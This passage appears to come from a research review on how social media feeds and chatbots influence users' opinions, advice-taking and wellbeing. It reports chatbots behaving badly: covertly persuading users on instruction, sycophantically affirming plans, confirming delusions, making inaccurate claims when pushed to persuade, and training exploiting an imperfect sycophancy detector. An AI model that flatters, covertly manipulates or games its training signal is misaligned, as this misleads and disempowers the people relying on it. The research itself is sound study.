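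Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, which is to subtract points from replies that endorse a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. Applying the penalty requires software that can detect agreement, including agreement implied by omission, and training against an imperfect detector tends to produce replies that exploit its mistakes. Even with a perfect detector, the model would go back to agreeing with the false belief 40% of the time.

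## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Simulations can show that a feed might change its users. To test whether a real feed does, researchers give some randomly chosen users a different feed and later ask both groups the same questions. Because chance decides who gets which feed, a clear difference between the groups' answers shows the effect of one feed relative to the other. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

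### The 2020 election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments with social media feeds during the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and left others on the default algorithm.

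Switching people to a chronological feed greatly changed what they saw. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% fewer uncivil posts, according to the project's own summary, the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. However, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other.

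Other experiments in the project had similar results. Removing reshared posts cut the share of political news in people's Facebook feeds by more than half but did not measurably change their political attitudes. Showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on their attitudes. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads for six weeks and detected no change in polarization, knowledge or turnout. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

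The one exception was that people who no longer saw reshared posts knew less about the news, presumably because they had been getting a lot of it from reshares.

David Lazer, who worked on the first four papers, took the findings to mean that people on Facebook look for material they already agree with and that the algorithm makes it easier to find (Fortune, 2023). If so, a feed has little political influence of its own.

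### What a null result leaves open

An effect can be too small to detect and still matter across a large population. The invented feed, for example, moved 100 million people by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale. If opinions were spread evenly along the scale, a simple survey would need about 330,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would lower the number, but not to the few thousand that academics can usually recruit. The experiments on feeds therefore can't confirm or rule out effects that small.

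Some of the changes were also small. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, makes this point about Bergeron-Boutin's experiment in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The researchers removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. There was little to remove for the median user, because untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of content. But for the most exposed 2.5% of users, those sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among heavy consumers either, though their estimates for that group are less precise.

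Facebook's algorithm was also not running quite as normal during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. This seriously weakens the inference that Facebook's normal algorithm shields people from untrustworthy news better than a chronological feed does. It is a less direct objection to the finding about attitudes, because if the emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, the wider gap still had no visible effect on what people thought.

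Rizoiu also objects to the research arrangement with Meta. The 2026 paper has 30 authors, 12 of whom are current or former Meta employees, and its measurements depend on Meta's systems. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it a model.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. They said that three months might be too short, that people get information from other places, and that the platforms had already been around for a long time. If an algorithm changes people mostly in their first months with it, an experiment that removes it years later will miss the change. Testing this requires switching the algorithm on for people who have been living without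 it.

### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each one to either feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 participants answered surveys both before and after this period.

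Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological feed. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed on the same one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
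| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All attitudes on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

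The combined index is the best single figure because testing many questions separately will produce some differences by chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 0.12. People did not noticeably switch parties, and they did not come to dislike the other party more.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a platform's own feed can shift political opinions. The feed did it from a low autonomy level. The changes also seem to have gone mostly one way. Republicans and Independents account for the shift, while Democrats' views barely moved, so there was no opposite movement on the left to cancel it out. (The sample is too small to test this split reliably.)

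### Why switching it off did not reverse the change

If the feed algorithm affected people's opinions only while they used it, switching it off should have moved those opinions by about −0.12 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues found a change of +0.02, in a sample three times as large as the one for switching it on. That result is too far from −0.12 to be due to chance.

To begin explaining their results, the researchers collected the first 100 posts in the chronological and algorithmic feeds of several hundred participants. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%). Its share of liberal posts was slightly larger (33% versus 32%).

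Some people then followed the accounts they had found this way. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. This also changed their chronological feeds, which after seven weeks on the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off would therefore keep seeing posts from accounts they had followed while using it.

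Suppose that 40% of a platform's users want lower taxes, and that in its first few months the algorithm raises the figure to 46% by getting people to follow certain accounts. Years later, researchers switch half the users to a chronological feed. These users still follow the same accounts and hold the same opinions, so a survey finds 46% in both groups. The researchers correctly report that removing the algorithm had no effect, but support for lower taxes is still six points higher than if nobody had ever used the algorithm.

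The Meta experiments all studied existing users, and the chronological-feed experiment moved them off an algorithm they were used to. Its null result is consistent with the algorithm having no influence, but also with the algorithm having already influenced users in a way that lasted. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving a platform seems to have political effects. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In 2020, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Unlike a change of feed, deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

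Other research makes it plausible that following an account can change what someone thinks. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports the effects of giving people an incentive to follow news accounts.

Still, the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinions. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed had shared their account names. In the raw data, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who didn't, a difference of about ten people.

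The asymmetry could also arise because the two groups differed from the start. People have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results. But a person who wants control over what they read might both pick the chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it, and reweighting on age or education would not correct for that. A cleaner test, which only the platform could easily run, would assign new users to one feed or the other at random, follow them for a year, and then switch the algorithm off for half of those who had it.

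### How far the X result extends

The main finding is based on the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, split about evenly between the two conditions. Researchers inside a company can study far more people. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups. The experiment changed recommendations about as much as the company's routine tests do.

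Not everyone used the feed they were assigned. About 85% of participants said they had kept to it always or most of the time, and a browser extension that some of them installed gave a figure of 89%. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which tends to understate an effect. Their estimates for those who complied were very similar.

It is harder to know whether the finding would hold elsewhere. The experiment covered only active American users of X in the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the platform and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X could also have changed its algorithm partway through without telling anyone. Even the simplest effects of a feed can depend on when they are measured. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user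 a chronological feed and finds that this lowers engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but raises it in about a third of the months.

The shift towards conservative views may be particular to X, and its cause is uncertain. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this case happened to be more conservative. That would explain the shift without an ideological purpose, and it fits an earlier finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. The experiment doesn't show whether engagement or ideology was the reason, because it measured only what the algorithm promoted, but the influence on the people whose views moved is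 the same either way.

### Reordering hostile posts

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept the algorithm but used a browser extension to change one thing about its output, again without X's cooperation. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

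Whenever a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to a server, where a language model checked the posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A political post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them. In both, the control group's feeds kept their original order.

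In the summer before the 2024 election, 1,256 people took part for ten days, and the reordering ran for the last seven. Afterwards they rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

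The two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, which is reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling effect. One change to the feed cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the other raised it by only 23%. It would be odd if such unequal changes had truly equal effects, so the similarity may be partly luck. The researchers included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. They surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, so the results don't show how long the effects lasted.

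Piccardi and colleagues compared a ranking they designed themselves with X's own algorithm. They showed that someone who controls the order of posts could change how people feel about their opponents, which is closer to performative power than to influence that has already occurred. Because X's algorithm was the baseline, the experiment doesn't show that this algorithm makes people more hostile than they would be without it. The best evidence on that question is Gauthier's study, which found no effect on affective polarization.

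The X experiment and the Meta studies changed different things, so their results don't contradict each other, though Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that they appear to. A chronological feed on Facebook brings more political posts and fewer uncivil ones, and those changes could offset each other. The X experiment avoided that problem by moving only hostile posts.

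*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the same general idea in a larger and much longer experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value. Another added news from reliable sources. Together, the alternatives lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

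Six months of reordering feeds had about the same effect as one week. The comparison is rough, because Stray and colleagues used different rankings, could not change what people saw on their phones, and measured the gap between the parties rather than warmth towards opponents. But it does not support the idea that a feed's effect keeps growing. Stray and colleagues suspect that users had settled into a new equilibrium by the end. They argue that a platform could run such a ranking indefinitely and apply it to everyone, whereas most attempts to reduce polarization are one-off conversations or lessons.

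### Time, sleep and wellbeing

Feeds have clearer effects on how people spend their time. In the 2020 election study, people on the algorithm spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average American user, while people on the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the algorithm group. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that people who lost the algorithm spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. The experiment therefore largely compared one company's algorithm with a mixture of a chronological feed and other companies' algorithms.

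A platform can change what its feed shows without people spending less time on it. In Stray's experiment, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing algorithm was not maximizing the time people spent there.

It can be surprisingly hard to reduce how much people use a platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between one and five in the morning, showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. When those users watched the sleep reminders, the recommender adjusted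 and showed them more celebrities.

There is less evidence that feeds affect wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on it from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none after six months. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and less sad while scrolling, by about five and four points on a 100-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Participants given alternative feeds in Stray and colleagues' study also reported slightly worse experiences of using social media overall, mainly in the groups whose feeds added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

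### Attitudes and preferences

Most of the political outcomes in these experiments are attitudes or beliefs, which can change without altering a person's underlying preferences. Someone who comes to think that prosecutors are treating Trump unfairly may still want fair trials but now doubt that he is getting one. Policy priorities are closer to preferences, since they concern what a person wants the government to work on, but a voter can also give crime a higher priority because his feed has convinced him that it is rising. Partisanship is usually more stable than attitudes, beliefs or priorities, and seven weeks on X's algorithm did not change it.

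People's behavior on a platform is also ambiguous. A person who still follows an activist after turning the algorithm off may have developed a taste for such posts, or may just not have bothered to unfollow. The late-night viewers may have liked celebrities all along, as Luo and colleagues believe, or the clips may have given some of them a new interest. The data fit the first explanation rather well, since the extra viewing is linked to changes in what the recommender served. But the researchers observed viewing, not taste, and people would watch the same videos whether the recommender had begun to serve an old interest or had created a new one.

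To measure an induced preference shift, researchers could assign people to different feeds for a year, then offer them all the same wide choice of things to read and watch, away from the platform and in random order. Differences in what the groups chose would be better evidence of changed tastes than clicks on a feed that has been adapting to each user. The researchers could also tell people how they had changed and ask whether they approved. None of the experiments in this section did this, so the preference shifts simulated in research on recommender training have not been tested directly on real users.

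## What studies of chatbot advice and persuasion have found

Chatbots are easier to experiment on than feeds because researchers don't need a platform's cooperation. They can give a commercial language model their own instructions, have some people discuss politics with it and others discuss a nonpolitical topic, and compare the two groups' opinions. Most of these experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers have told it to persuade people and paid those people to talk to it, which is quite different from everyday use.

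### Persuasion in a single conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for set positions on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points towards the position it argued for.

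Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect doesn't require a conversation. In one of the experiments, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 7 points, while talking to it shifted them by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Statements that looked like facts persuaded people best. Models instructed to supply information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model about the person it was talking to, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for ten times the computing power in training. But two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so a developer's later training choices can matter more than size. The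 methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### Against debate champions and canvassers

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would have done. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's attitudes, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

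| Persuader | Shift in attitude (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

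The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Both versions of the AI replied only after the other person wrote, so they would get the same autonomy level, although the unrestricted version was considerably more persuasive.

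False claims could also persuade people. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Of those participants, 2,782 rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining effect of the AI, about a seventh of the original, may still matter if people have many such conversations, but the experiment did not test weekly conversations over ten months.

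### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined whether a chatbot could change people's minds if they used it for their own purposes and its owner had secretly instructed it to persuade them.

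Researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

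Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. It shifted support for the government paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, compared with an estimated 1 point for the covert arguments, which could easily be chance.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up universal basic income (UBI), and after five weeks only a third of its users had been in a conversation where it did. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. Even so, only 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic by the end, and UBI came up in about 3.4% of their conversations.

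Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it is relevant to many other topics, including jobs, personal finances and AI itself. Most political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues suggest that political subjects are rare elsewhere too. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

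Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots are very persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that these conversations rarely arise in ordinary use. Their data show that rarity doesn't fully explain why the chatbot changed people's views so little. They estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did get a persuasive message. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot many openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as people expected to give it few, but their views changed no more. An aside about universal basic income (UBI) in a conversation about rent is probably a weak argument. Sentences mentioning UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

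Some of the tenfold difference also comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This figure is only a guide, because people weren't assigned to this group at random. If the open conversation's effect had faded as quickly as the effects of GPT-4o conversations did in the 2025 experiments, it would have fallen to about 0.13 to 0.15 SD within a month, still roughly four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

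A company that tried this would also run some risk of being discovered. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to push harder to get bigger effects, which would make the persuasion easier to notice. This is plausible, but so far people have only said they were less willing to keep using the assistant. During the eight weeks, the covert group used it about as much as everyone else.

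### What one topic and eight weeks leave open

A company could slant its chatbot slightly to the left or right on many issues, from rents to policing, which would give it more opportunities to influence users than slanting it on a single policy. Velez and colleagues point out that this would also give auditors more chances to detect the slant. They expect smaller effects on subjects where people already have firm views, so findings on universal basic income (UBI) may make covert persuasion look easier than it usually is.

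Other features of the experiment could make influencing people look harder than it is. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and didn't train it to be persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. Weekly surveys of the participants showed no sign that the effect was growing, but someone who has relied on the same assistant for five years might trust it more than someone who has used it for three months.

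The main test also provides little evidence about topics that users raise themselves, but a smaller experiment on the same platform provides some. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A slant in the answer to a question that people ask can therefore have a noticeable effect, even when the slant is an unintended result of training.

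X's algorithm moved political attitudes by about 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, more than three times the estimate for the covert chatbot. Nobody is known to have instructed the algorithm to persuade anyone. The two experiments differed in the questions they used and their confidence intervals overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a feed has an obvious advantage because it can show political posts to people who never asked for them, while a chatbot can usually discuss politics only after someone brings up a related subject.

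### Advice that people ask for

People who ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage give it a chance to influence them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

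People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following the chatbot's advice even when the researchers' software rated it as high-stakes, as did 62% of people with the most serious problems. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

None of these percentages measures influence in Dahl's sense. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with back pain to walk more, and 75 of them do. If 60 would have walked more anyway, the chatbot's influence on walking is 0.15, not 0.75. We can't learn from the control group how many people would have acted anyway, because its members got advice about hobbies, and following that is different from following advice about a marriage. A better comparison would be people with the same problems who didn't consult a chatbot. All the figures also depend on people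 reporting their own behaviour accurately.

The advice did little for people's wellbeing. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to remove harmful advice before anyone saw it, but the filter rarely removed anything.

People normally learn whom to trust by seeing how past advice turned out, but they can't do this if they never find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. For some participants, the model had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation, and for others it had always argued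 for the wrong one.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. A person who asks a chatbot whether to confront her sister will never be shown the correct answer. She may see how the conversation with her sister goes, but not how things would have gone if she had kept quiet.

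Repeated use may change how people feel about asking a chatbot for advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for some participants, to answers from a long questionnaire for others, and to no personal information for the rest.

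Personalization made little difference to most outcomes. It didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its bad suggestions, and after the first session people were less inclined to take a personalized chatbot's advice. The clearer changes came with repeated use over the five days, as all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and became more willing to act on its advice. By the end, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

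Participants in two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people, but those whose chatbot had read their questionnaire did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but that is a guess. A bigger uncertainty is how much five days of answering questions about their relationships would have changed people by itself. The study couldn't measure this because everyone in it talked to a chatbot.

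### Advice that agrees with the user

Much of the worry about chatbot advice concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict can make people less willing to act considerately towards the other person. They also found that chatbots were more sycophantic than people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues object that most of the human advice in that comparison came from Reddit, where users tend to be argumentative. This objection applies to the comparison between chatbots and people, but not to the finding about how sycophancy affects the person who receives it.

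Maier and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human advisors on more even terms. Each participant had a chance of winning £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample, including the human advisors, was 572 people.

The chatbot affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and it never openly challenged anyone. Participants noticed that it tended to agree with them, but still rated it as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, with differences of around 0.9 standard deviations or more.

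Their donations hardly reflected this. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The numbers are too imprecise to show that advice has no effect, since they are compatible with the chatbot having lowered donations by £10 or raised them by £1. But they show that a high rating for an advisor is poor evidence that the advisor changed what people did.

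Users may also have influenced the model, persuading it to suggest smaller donations. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with users, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

### Situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments like these use tasks set by researchers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to screen and grade the conversations, so that no researcher had to read private chats, and checked the models' grades against human grades on a test set.

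Researchers have looked for situational disempowerment in chatbot conversations. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it makes any of these worse. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

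This is narrower than influence. A chatbot that corrected her mistaken belief about the forest would also have influenced her, but it would have made her more empowered.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are or what they did next. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls access to drugs and knows far more than the patient. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but a doctor who acts in the patient's interest doesn't disempower them. Disempowerment is *actual* when the person adopts a distorted belief, makes a judgment that isn't their own or acts against their values.

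| Kind of distortion | Where the potential comes from | A severe case | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user lets it decide in many areas of life | 0.018% |

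Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. When moderate cases are included, the rate varies widely by subject, from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, to about 5% in those about health or about society and culture, to below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly uses a chatbot to talk about a troubled marriage.

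In the worst cases of reality distortion, users often brought a suspicion, such as that their colleagues were spying on them, and Claude agreed emphatically. The users then built on that agreement and returned to seek more of it. Claude seldom made up a false story by itself. In cases involving actions, users often asked Claude to write complete messages to a partner or relative and seemed to send them unchanged. Some later regretted it and told Claude that the message hadn't sounded like them.

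Regret of this kind is one of the few signs of actual disempowerment that can appear in a transcript. The real rates are probably higher, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell it. Regret is also a poor way to detect false beliefs, because most users who had adopted a distorted view of reality still believed it and expressed no regret, like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories.

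Neither potential nor actual disempowerment shows how much difference Claude made. Someone who already suspected their colleagues might have become just as convinced by talking to a friend or brooding alone. To find out, researchers would need to compare Claude's users with similar people who didn't talk to Claude, or who talked to a version that disagreed with them more.

In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This fits with Maier's finding that participants trusted an advisor that agreed with them, and it is a problem for any developer who trains a model on such ratings. The rate of moderate or severe potential in this feedback seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models, the users, or the mix of people who left feedback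 changed.

### Whether behaviour follows

Campaigns and charities need people to act, which surveys of attitudes don't measure. In the last part of their contest, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than that same comparison group.

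This AI had instructions to raise money, while ChatGPT in Maier's experiment only had to advise. That difference could explain why only this AI changed donations, though the sums and charities also differed. The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

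Changing someone's mind and getting them to act may also require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

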